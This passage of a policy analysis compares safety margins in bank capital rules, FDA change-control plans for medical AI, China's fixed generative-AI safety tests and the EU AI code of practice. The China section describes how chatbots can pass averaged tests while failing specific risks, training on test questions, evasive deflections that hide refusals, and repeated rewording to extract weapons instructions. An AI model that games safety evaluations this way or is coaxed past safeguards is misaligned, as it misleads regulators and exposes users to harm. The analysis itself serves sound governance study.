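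The evidence on investors is mixed. Couaillier and colleagues found that some risky bank bonds fell further in price in early 2020 if the issuing bank was close to the buffer, but they had data for only 27 banks and call this evidence cursory. Berrospide and colleagues cite another European study that found evidence against higher funding costs at such banks.

Economists disagree about whether using the buffer would have been in banks' financial interest. Berrospide and colleagues report that the International Monetary Fund examined 72 large banks and found that using the buffer made financial sense only for banks accounting for 5% of the group's market value. *The EU macroprudential review should prioritize removing regulatory overlaps*, a 2023 policy note from SUERF, a European network of financial economists, argues the opposite. Its writers had found that a bank would earn more by using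 its buffer than by shrinking and losing customers. They also object that the ECB, Federal Reserve, Bank of England and Basel papers don't identify what stops banks from using buffers. This gap makes it hard to design a remedy, because removing the dividend limits won't help much if banks are mainly worried about rating agencies.

Without penalties for using the buffer, banks might use it in good years and have none left for a crisis. Berrospide and colleagues call the buffers a double-edged sword, because the penalties that made banks build up so much capital before 2020 probably also made them unwilling to use it.

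Higher requirements can also reduce the cushions of capital that banks choose to hold above the minimum. Juselius, Ponte Marques and Tarashev (2025), in *Banks’ regulatory risk tolerance*, followed 17 US and 17 euro-area banks over 68 quarters. After the 2008 crisis, banks aimed for smaller cushions and accepted a higher risk of breaching their requirements, especially where those requirements were higher. Raising requirements therefore added less capital than the increase suggests, because banks met part of it from their existing cushions. The banks that accepted the most risk were the ones that tended to cut lending when their cushions shrank.

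### Buffers that regulators can release

The remedy with the most support is to lower the buffer requirement during a crisis. If the regulator released one percentage point of the example bank's buffer, the dividend limits would begin at 6% instead of 7%, and the bank with $6 billion of capital would no longer need to cut $14 billion of loans. The UK did something similar during the pandemic by cutting its *countercyclical buffer*, an extra requirement that regulators raise and lower with the state of the economy. This seems to have worked better than telling banks that they were free to use their buffers. Research cited in the July 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* found that the banks whose requirements were cut the most tightened their lending less.

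The Bank of England now wants to replace the UK's buffers with a single one that it can release in a crisis and that banks can use without automatic limits on payouts. It intends to pursue this with regulators abroad. As a first step, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, says in its *Statement on enhancing the usability and releasability of capital buffers* (2026) that it could cut the extra buffers of large domestic banks to zero in a system-wide crisis. It would then say how long it expected not to raise them again.

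The Bank decided not to set a rebuilding schedule in advance because crises differ too much, and has promised example scenarios instead. Banks will have to trust the regulator's later judgment, and regulators have the same commitment problem as the Soviet planner.

The plan would let regulators release a buffer and would remove the automatic payout limits. Regulators would decide when to release a buffer, so a bank couldn't demand it and probably wouldn't get it if it alone were in trouble. Removing the payout limits would give banks more usable headroom, since each could decide for itself when to draw on the buffer.

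The Bank also proposed changes to the *leverage ratio*, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures without weighting them for risk. It would cut the minimum from 3.25% to 3% and add a 0.25% buffer that the Bank could release, turning part of the minimum back into a margin. With the other changes in the package, the leverage ratio that large UK banks need to maintain would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England announces plan to relax bank capital requirements* (2026) reported that some members of the committee behind the plan worried it might encourage more borrowing in financial markets. Some respondents to the Bank's earlier review thought that banks would pass the benefit of lower requirements to shareholders instead of lending more.

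The ECB proposed in December 2025 to merge the euro area's buffers into two, one of which authorities could lower in bad times. Zawya's *ECB proposes simpler bank capital rules* reported that the ECB wanted fewer requirements but not lower ones, and that the plan needed the European Commission's approval. US regulators instead lowered the leverage requirement for the largest banks, effective April 1, 2026, according to the Bank of England. This could make the other buffers somewhat easier to use, because a bank can't draw on them if it reaches its leverage limit first.

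### Where banking differs from safety licensing

A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss at any bank, whatever caused the loss. A regulator can therefore measure how far a bank is above the minimum and lower the requirement by, say, one percentage point. Frontier AI has no common unit for measuring how far a model is from causing serious harm across different models and dangers. A developer's safeguards also can't substitute for one another. For example, better protection against theft of a model does not make up for poor testing of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

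Even the banking figure is less reliable than it looks, because risk weights are estimates, often from the banks' own models. The leverage ratio exists partly to guard against errors in these estimates. Average risk weights in the UK have fallen over the past decade. The Bank of England attributes some of this to safer lending, but also notes growth in complex and opaque loans whose risks are harder to judge. A bank that underestimates its risks will seem to have more headroom than it does, as Boeing did when it underestimated the danger of an MCAS failure. AI developers have far less data on past losses to help them catch such mistakes.

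The margins also serve different purposes. Bank regulators want banks to spend the buffer in a crisis because the public needs the loans, and banks can rebuild it from later profits. A reactor owner who takes out a backup pump mostly saves the company money. The public usually gains if fear of the regulator keeps that owner well above the minimum, so reluctance to use the margin, which is a problem in banking, could be good for nuclear safety. Some uses of margin in AI also can't be undone. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't get them back from everyone who has copied them.

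The banking evidence is most relevant to safeguards that turn out to be useless. An AI developer that is legally free to drop such a safeguard may still keep it if it expects bad publicity or an investigation for dropping it. The bank studies are stronger evidence of this pressure than the nuclear operators' complaints about optional measures, because they measured what banks did when regulators had openly encouraged them to use their buffers.

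## Medical AI devices whose future changes are approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally authorized medical devices as fixed products. If a company later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. Retraining machine-learning software on new data can count as such a change, because it can alter how the software performs on any patient. A company can apply each time it retrains the software, or leave the software unchanged while scanners, treatments and patients change. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on overseeing medical AI after approval, companies generally lock their models after authorization.

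In 2019 the FDA proposed a third option, the *predetermined change control plan*. A company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The company can then make those changes without applying again.

### What the law allows

Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, a company needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes, so a company can't get an unsafe or ineffective one authorized by promising to improve it.

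The law also limits how updates affect later applications. Companies often bring a new device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA reviewed. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This rule weakens the ratchet effect, because an improvement made under a plan does not immediately become the standard for the company's next application.

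The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which explains each at length.

### The three parts of a plan

A plan starts with a list of changes. The FDA wants only a limited number, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from more types of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients the device already covers. The device's intended use must stay the same. The company also states whether people or software will carry out the updates, how often they will happen, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

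The plan then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update. The company sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. If a new version fails, the company must record the failure and hold back the update. It may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

The last part is an impact assessment. The company compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes might affect one another and what they would do together.

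If the FDA and the company can't resolve problems with a plan, the company can withdraw it and still get the device authorized. Once the FDA authorizes a plan, the company decides whether and when to use it. The company runs the tests, updates the label and keeps records. The FDA doesn't look at the results before release, and doesn't intend to re-review the adequacy of the updates when the company next applies for something else. The company therefore checks its own work, but each update, unlike Boeing's unreviewed expansion of MCAS, has to pass tests that the FDA accepted beforehand.

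Companies do not have to use a plan, but if they do, they must follow it. A device updated in breach of its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. The pass mark a company proposes therefore becomes a legal minimum for its updates.

### One update inside the plan and one outside

Suppose the FDA authorizes a tool that looks for tumors on chest scans. On a fixed test set of 1,000 scans with tumors and 1,000 without, it finds 900 of the tumors, for a *sensitivity* of 90%, and raises 100 false alarms. The plan lets the company retrain the tool on new scans to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity on this test set stays at 87% or higher.

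The company retrains the tool, and the new version finds 890 tumors and raises 70 false alarms. Its sensitivity is 89%, so the company can release it. If hospitals use it on 100,000 patients, 1% of whom have a tumor, it will miss

1,000 × (0.90 − 0.89) = 10 more tumors

and raise

99,000 × (0.10 − 0.07) = 2,970 fewer false alarms

The company has used one of its three points of headroom to reduce false alarms. Hospitals might want that, since each false alarm can lead to further tests, but ten patients have a tumor missed as a result. The FDA accepted this kind of tradeoff when it authorized the plan. Without a plan, the company would have needed permission to make the tradeoff, and probably even to release a retrained version that did better on both measures.

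The company then retrains the tool to spot broken ribs on the same scans, and it finds 95% of them. The plan doesn't mention ribs, so the company must apply again, however good the result. The FDA gives a similar example, in which the maker of a tool that checks feeding tubes on X-rays retrains it to recognize collapsed lungs.

A listed change can also fall outside the plan because of how the company tests it. In another FDA example, a company retrains its ventilator software for a group of patients named in the plan, but can't use the agreed method for establishing the correct answers in the test. It needs a new submission because it uses a different method.

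### How small changes add up

Suppose the tumor tool's plan had instead allowed each version to be up to three points worse than the one before it. After five updates that each used the full allowance, sensitivity would be

90 − 5 × 3 = 75%

although no single update broke the rule. A floor tied to the original version prevents this, but it has a weakness too. If one update raised sensitivity to 94%, the next could drop it straight to 87%, and doctors who had come to rely on the better version might not expect the fall.

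The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the most recent one, and its guidance lets each plan set how much loss is permitted. If a plan allowed a three-point loss in either comparison, a tool at 94% could fall no lower than 91% in its next update. It could still fall back to 87% over three updates, so this testing is a much milder constraint than a ratchet.

Different kinds of change can also combine badly. A tool might work well with a new scanner and with a new group of patients, but not with that group on that scanner. The impact assessment is supposed to cover such combinations, but the company writes it before the updated models exist, so some of it must be guesswork. Testing the finished version against the original is better protection if the test set includes enough of the difficult combinations.

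A fixed test set becomes less trustworthy with repeated use. A version of the tumor tool whose true sensitivity was only 85% would have about a 4% chance of reaching 87% on the test set by luck. If the company tried 20 such versions and their results were independent, at least one would be more likely than not to pass. Results on the same scans would be correlated, which lowers that probability, but the company would still be picking the luckiest version. The FDA asks companies how they will guard against this when they reuse test data.

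### Changes that nobody listed

A company can include a change in its plan only if it anticipates the change. In one FDA example, a company retrains software that raises an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The new model can predict instability before it begins, which the company had not planned for. The company must make a new submission to advertise that ability.

The restriction is sensible, because the planned tests didn't measure prediction and doctors might act on a false warning. But if the predictions are good, the restriction makes patients wait longer for a useful warning. A plan therefore works best for steady improvement at a known task and helps much less when retraining produces a new ability.

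Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too. If researchers discovered that an agreed test was misleading, the company would have to keep using it, stop updating the device under the plan, or apply again. This is a milder form of the problem where a firm can't drop a useless safeguard, since the company can still leave the device as it was.

### A real update

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve that was developed under a plan. Fibresolve reads lung scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, IMVARIA, took part in the study.

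The first version used only the scan. The second combines the first with a newer type of model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If the breathing measurement is missing, the device uses only the first version. The plan treated all this as one planned change, so a single entry can cover a lot of technical change.

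The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The newer version correctly identified three more patients with the disease, raising sensitivity from 41.0% to 44.6%. It also correctly cleared three more patients without the disease, raising specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. These gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

The plan required evidence that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse on either measure, not that it was better. The update passed comfortably, with a 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity that ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. Ten points is a generous allowance for a device that finds 41% of cases. A version that lost the full 10 points would have failed, because the test also allowed for chance, but one a few points worse could probably have passed.

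The test patients were the same ones IMVARIA had used to win authorization for the first version. This makes the comparison fair, but their records came from two US centers and dated from 2005 to 2018. The result is good evidence that the update did not worsen performance on those patients, but much weaker evidence of how either version performs on patients today.

### How common and how public the plans are

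Most companies have not used the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, or about 17%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anesthesiology. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024, so the share may have grown since. Many devices already on sale were authorized before plans were available. By June 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*.

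The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance each update must reach and how users will learn of it. It also recommends that labels give the device's current performance, which would let a hospital notice a decline. The recommendations are not binding, and companies may leave out trade secrets.

Public summaries have often left out other information too. Of the 168 devices authorized in 2024, 43.5% had summaries that reported patients' sex, and 15.5% had summaries that reported race or ethnicity. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a retrained model has become worse for one group while its average performance held steady. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites audits of older and recent FDA submissions, which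 found that the submissions persistently omitted technical details needed to judge a model's reliability and changes to it.

### Monitoring after release

A plan controls the changes a company makes to its device, but a device can also get worse when nobody changes it. If a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients, a locked model may make more mistakes. Retraining is one remedy, and a plan makes it quicker, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

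The FDA's main database for device problems is poorly suited to detecting gradual decline. It collects reports of adverse events, and *AEGIS* points out that gradual decline is not a reportable event. If the tumor tool went from detecting 90% of tumors to 85% over two years, it would miss 50 more in every thousand, but no single day's results would look different enough to report.

Hospitals can also miss a decline if they track the wrong number. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulated a model that predicts patients' risk over 12 months while the share of patients with the outcome gradually shifted. The model still ranked high-risk patients above low-risk ones about as well as before, so the usual accuracy score stayed near 0.83. But the average gap between predicted and true risk grew from 2 to 12 percentage points. If the model told a doctor that a patient's risk was 20%, the true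 risk might have been 32%. A simulation can't show how often this happens, but the paper also cites studies of hospital sepsis models whose predictions drifted similarly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Chakraborty complains that FDA guidance doesn't specify how companies should measure safety over time. That seems fair, because the 2024 guidance sets no common measure and no level of decline at which a company must act. The FDA does ask companies to describe their monitoring, and suggests that those without a plan for tracking real-world performance explain why they don't need one. It also asks whether the company could return devices to an earlier version. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance goes further by discussing plans for detecting changes in the data a device receives, as *From Bench to Bedside* describes.

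Monitoring could also correct for an aging test set. The tumor tool's company could replace old scans with recent ones, but 87% on the new set might be harder or easier to reach than 87% on the old one. The company could run the original version on the new scans to measure how much of any difference in scores came from the scans.

### Devices that update themselves or generate text

The FDA will consider plans for devices that retrain themselves without a person approving each step. It suggests that companies limit how far automatic updates may go, and notes that updates tailored to one hospital may need different monitoring from updates sent to every hospital that uses the device.

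Generative AI is harder to fit into a pre-approved change plan. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, noted that the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device. During 2026 the agency gave at least two such devices "Breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. Both devices write draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

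On August 18, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating such devices. It is not a proposed rule or draft guidance. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency sees several ways these devices can change after release, including changes to the underlying model, its instructions, the filters on its answers and the user interface. The amount of computing a change takes is a poor guide to its importance. Afdideh and colleagues catalogue 48 ways to alter a trained model and note that some substantially change its behavior with almost no computing.

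Many of these devices also run on a model from another company, which may update it after the device is on sale, as National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out. The device maker can't list changes that its supplier hasn't announced. A supplier's update could push the device outside its approved range without any action by the device maker, which holds the authorization. The FDA is considering whether monitoring should cover the underlying model as well as the device, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Device makers could ask suppliers for advance notice or continued access to the old version, but a small company may lack the bargaining power to get either.

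A fixed test set is also less useful for devices that users can ask almost anything. The FDA is exploring an approach closer to how hospitals judge doctors. A device would first take tests of its medical knowledge, safety and communication, and then show that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. The scrutiny would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A company could repeat these tests after each change, even an unforeseen one, so it would have less need to list changes in advance. But passing a broad test is weaker evidence about any particular task than a result on that task alone, such as finding 890 of 1,000 tumors.

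The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but monitoring is the weakest part of the existing system. The comment period closed on October 19. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health center, told the health news site STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", both on generative AI in general and on narrower topics.

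## China's fixed tests for generative AI services

Since August 2023, China has required most public chatbots to go through a safety assessment. A company asks its model a sample of test questions and compares the results with published pass marks. The pass marks are the same as in the first draft of October 2023, although models have improved a great deal since then.

### Who has to file

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company or university that builds a model without offering it to the public is exempt. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. An earlier draft required an assessment for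 every public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final wording could still cover almost any chatbot that discusses the news with large numbers of people.

The provider applies through its local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and completes the filing with the national office. An app that only calls a model already on file needs a simpler local registration. The law calls this a filing, but it works much like a license. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules and block a foreign one. Some app stores now require a registration number before they list an app, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

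The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 apps and features had completed local registration by October 31, 2026. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these are not counts of models or companies. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the national total at 748 at the end of 2025, with 446 of those filed that year. Filings therefore averaged about 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

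### One assessment, step by step

The tests first appeared in final form in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003 from TC260, the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards. Its successor is a national standard with the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China (2025).

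Both use a list of 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", which covers subversion and separatism but also terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of people's rights, such as their privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31.

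| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
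| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Suppose a company has trained a chatbot on 50 million documents. Its staff read 4,000 of them and find problems in 120, below the limit of 160. Software scans 5 million and flags 80,000, below the limit of 100,000. The staff then ask the chatbot 1,000 questions about the listed risks and judge 930 of the answers acceptable. Software checks another 1,000 answers and also finds 930 acceptable. The chatbot refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the minimum of 285. It also refuses 12 of the 300 questions it should answer, below the limit of 15.

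The chatbot passes, with three percentage points of headroom on its answers.

The two refusal tests work well as a pair, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. The second test must also include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid the subject of China.

The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. Under TC260-003, the legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal matters sign an in-house report, which goes to the regulator with the filing.

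### What a passing score can hide

Because the pass mark is an average, a chatbot can fail completely on one risk and still pass. The bank of 2,000 needs only 20 questions about privacy, for example. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, so a chatbot that got every one wrong would lose about one percentage point. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of the 500 questions concern one risk, about 12 will turn up in a sample of 300. A chatbot that answered all 12 and refused the rest would score

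(300 − 12) / 300 = 96%

and pass.

The score also depends on who wrote the questions. Each company builds its own question banks, and the standard sets their size and coverage but not their difficulty. Two companies with identical models could get quite different scores, and the one that wrote harder questions would appear to have less room above the minimum.

### Three years of the same numbers

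TC260 released the first draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), on October 11, 2023, and finished the document, TC260-003, four and a half months later. Turning it into a national standard took much longer. The draft standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), came out in May 2024, and the final version came out in April 2025. It took effect on November 1, 2025, 20 months after TC260-003 was released.

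The pass marks, sample sizes and minimum bank sizes in the table stayed the same in all four versions, but their legal weight changed. The first draft made the bank sizes mandatory. TC260-003 made them recommendations and kept the pass marks mandatory. The May 2024 draft moved all the numbers in the table to an appendix "for reference", and the final standard moved only the 90% mark for acceptable answers back into the main text.

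The standard is formally a recommendation, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes. In practice it is the benchmark for registering large models, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*.

Another change gave companies more freedom. The first draft would have made them file again after an important model update, but under TC260-003 they needed only a new in-house assessment. The Interim Measures still require companies to report changes to a filing, yet the CAC recorded one such change in September and October 2026, against 133 new filings. Most updates probably don't go back to the regulator, unless companies are filing new versions as new services.

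Although the pass marks are fixed, companies have had guidance since TC260-003 to update their question banks at least monthly and their lists of sensitive keywords at least weekly. They can therefore add newly discovered problems without waiting for a new standard, but they also decide which problems are worth adding.

On paper, then, China has avoided the ratchet. Companies that score 99% have not caused the pass mark to rise.

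### The regulator's unwritten demands

In practice, the regulator has asked for much more than the written minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report saying that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. These figures are 10 to 35 times the written minimum for the first question bank and 10 to 20 times the minimum for the second.

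CAC officials also tested models themselves. They visited start-ups and large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, and asked the models about sensitive political issues and President Xi Jinping, according to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*. An employee of one company in Hangzhou said passing took several months.

These reports weaken the main argument for fixed numbers, which is that a company can tell in advance whether it will pass. A start-up can still learn from the published figures roughly what to build and test. But if an official can ask for 70,000 questions where the document recommends 2,000, the company can't know how much margin it has. The reports date from the system's first year, and officials may have become more predictable since.

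The evidence on speed is also mixed. The growing number of filings shows that the system can handle many services, but the CAC's notice doesn't give the number of applications, the number of refusals or the time approval takes.

The tests do better on equal treatment, at least among Chinese companies, because the same pass marks apply to a start-up and to Alibaba. However, units of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, so established companies had a say in the test that newcomers must pass. Foreign developers are in a different position. Apple, for example, effectively had to find a Chinese partner for its AI features in China and chose Alibaba, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025).

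### Training to the test

The standard comes close to encouraging companies to train on their own test questions. It suggests that one way to make a model safer is to build a bank of questions that provoke risky outputs, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. It does not require the final assessment to use different questions. The FDA, by contrast, wants medical device companies to keep test data away from the people who train the model.

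9to5Mac, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a cottage industry of agencies that prepare AI companies for the assessment, much as tutors prepare students for the SAT.

Researchers have built tools around the same list of 31 risks. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) used it to test ten Chinese models, and *CHILLGuard* (2026) presents a filter that sorts content into the same categories. This work is useful if the list covers the right dangers. The two papers show that the standard directs effort toward the listed risks, but not that companies are passing with models that are unsafe in ordinary use.

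There is better evidence that a refusal rate can mislead. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that models often avoid a political request in Chinese without refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels. Such deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A chatbot that deflects harmless political questions could stay under the 5% refusal limit while telling users very little.

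Evidence on how safe Chinese chatbots are outside the tests is mixed. Woo (2025) reported in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* that researchers outside China often found them safer on some measures, with less violence and pornography and a lower risk of steering people toward self-harm. The tests may partly explain this, but so may the censored internet that supplies much of the training data. But Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Woo that Chinese chatbots can be easier to trick in English than American ones. The 2025 standard might help, because it added a recommendation that question banks cover every language a service supports, but it had been in force for less than two months when Woo's article appeared.

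Woo also describes American researchers who ran Chinese models on their own computers and found that much of the censorship disappeared. Such a model could still pass the 90% test, which applies to output before any filtering, because only three of the 31 risks directly concern challenges to the state: subversion, harm to national security or the country's image, and separatism. At the minimum of 50 questions each, these risks make up 150 of the 2,000 questions, or 7.5%, so a model that failed all of them could still score 92.5%. The refusal test ought to catch such a model, but the standard doesn't clearly say whether a company must switch off its filters for that test.

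### Political content and severe risks

Those three risks get far more attention in practice than their share of the list suggests. According to the 2024 Wall Street Journal report, about half of the refusal questions concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

None of the 31 risks mentions biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. A company could put questions about weapons under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but it can meet the standard without asking any. TC260-003 did include a sentence urging companies to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for these dangers. The draft national standard omitted the sentence less than three months later, and the final version doesn't include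 it either.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that the existing assessments and monitoring could be extended to more severe threats. That seems right for the administrative system, since companies already have to submit an assessment before launch. The pass marks would not carry over. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but if a model gave usable weapons instructions one time in ten, a person who reworded the request 20 times would have a

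1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

chance of getting them, assuming each attempt was independent. TC260-003 limited this kind of persistence by telling companies to take measures such as suspending users after three improper requests in a row or five in a day. With only three attempts, the chance falls to 27%. The 2025 standard lets each company choose its own limit.

Chinese bodies have dealt with severe risks mostly in separate documents whose provisions companies don't have to meet before launch. The AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, lists AI agents among the risks it would govern, but no binding rule on agents had followed by October 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, tested 15 Chinese code-writing models and in November 2025 rated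 two of them high risk.

A fixed set of questions would be a poor test for agents because the danger lies in what they do over many steps rather than in a single answer. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes a framework under development that directs regulators to decide where agents may operate in sensitive industries, and to use filing, testing and product recalls. China's planning agency has also called for faster work on a general AI law, as Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reported in July.

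## The EU code for general-purpose AI and its open-ended standards

China's tests apply the same numbers to every company, whereas the European Union's rules for the most capable AI models contain very few. Each developer sets its own limits on dangerous abilities and must stay below them by a safety margin, but the rules don't say how large the margin must be. Developers must also keep up with the "state of the art", so their duties can grow without a change to the rules.

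### The law, the code and the standards still to come

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risk from the abilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the amended text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also classify models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

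The Act lists the extra duties in four short points: developers must evaluate their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from attackers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and under the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has complied with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

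Developers may rely on the code only until there is a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, but following the code does not create this presumption.

| Layer | Is it binding? | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act's duties | Yes | The European Parliament and the Council of member governments amend the Act |
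| The computing threshold | Yes | The Commission amends it under Article 51(3) |
| The Code of Practice | No, companies choose to sign | The Commission's AI Office encourages reviews, with no fixed schedule |
| Harmonised standards | No, but following one creates a legal presumption | Standards bodies revise them |

Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it decides when that is. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build an equally capable model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But developers also use more computing power every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. If the Commission raised it, safety practices that had been legally required of some developers would become headroom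 above the legal minimum.

The experts who led the drafting assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code's main safety section, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports a projection by the research group Epoch AI that by 2030 over 200 notable models will pass even the threshold in several US state laws, which is ten times higher. At the end of July 2026, the EU threshold was still 10²⁵.

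### Limits and margins that developers choose

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework that covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful officials. For each danger, it must define *risk tiers*, measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached, and justify why these tiers keep the risk acceptable.

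The company then compares its model with its own criteria, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for uncertainty about whether the model will improve after the assessment, whether the tests missed some of its abilities, and whether users will get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

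*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a commentary in AI Frontiers (2025), credited the code with turning the Act's general requirements into concrete standards. That describes the procedures fairly. For example, the code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations and generally requires a company to involve outside evaluators. The description is much less accurate for the margin, for which the code gives no number or formula.

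The company first decides whether its margin is large enough. By the time it releases the model, it must explain the margin in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 more business days for the full one. The AI Office doesn't approve the model before release, so this isn't licensing in the strict sense, but it can object afterwards and order changes.

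The code therefore requires an "appropriate" safety margin, and only what a company keeps beyond that is headroom. Like a rule that a building must empty "promptly", this wording sets no exact threshold. A company has a lot of freedom in choosing its margin but can't be sure how much of it is headroom until the AI Office reacts.

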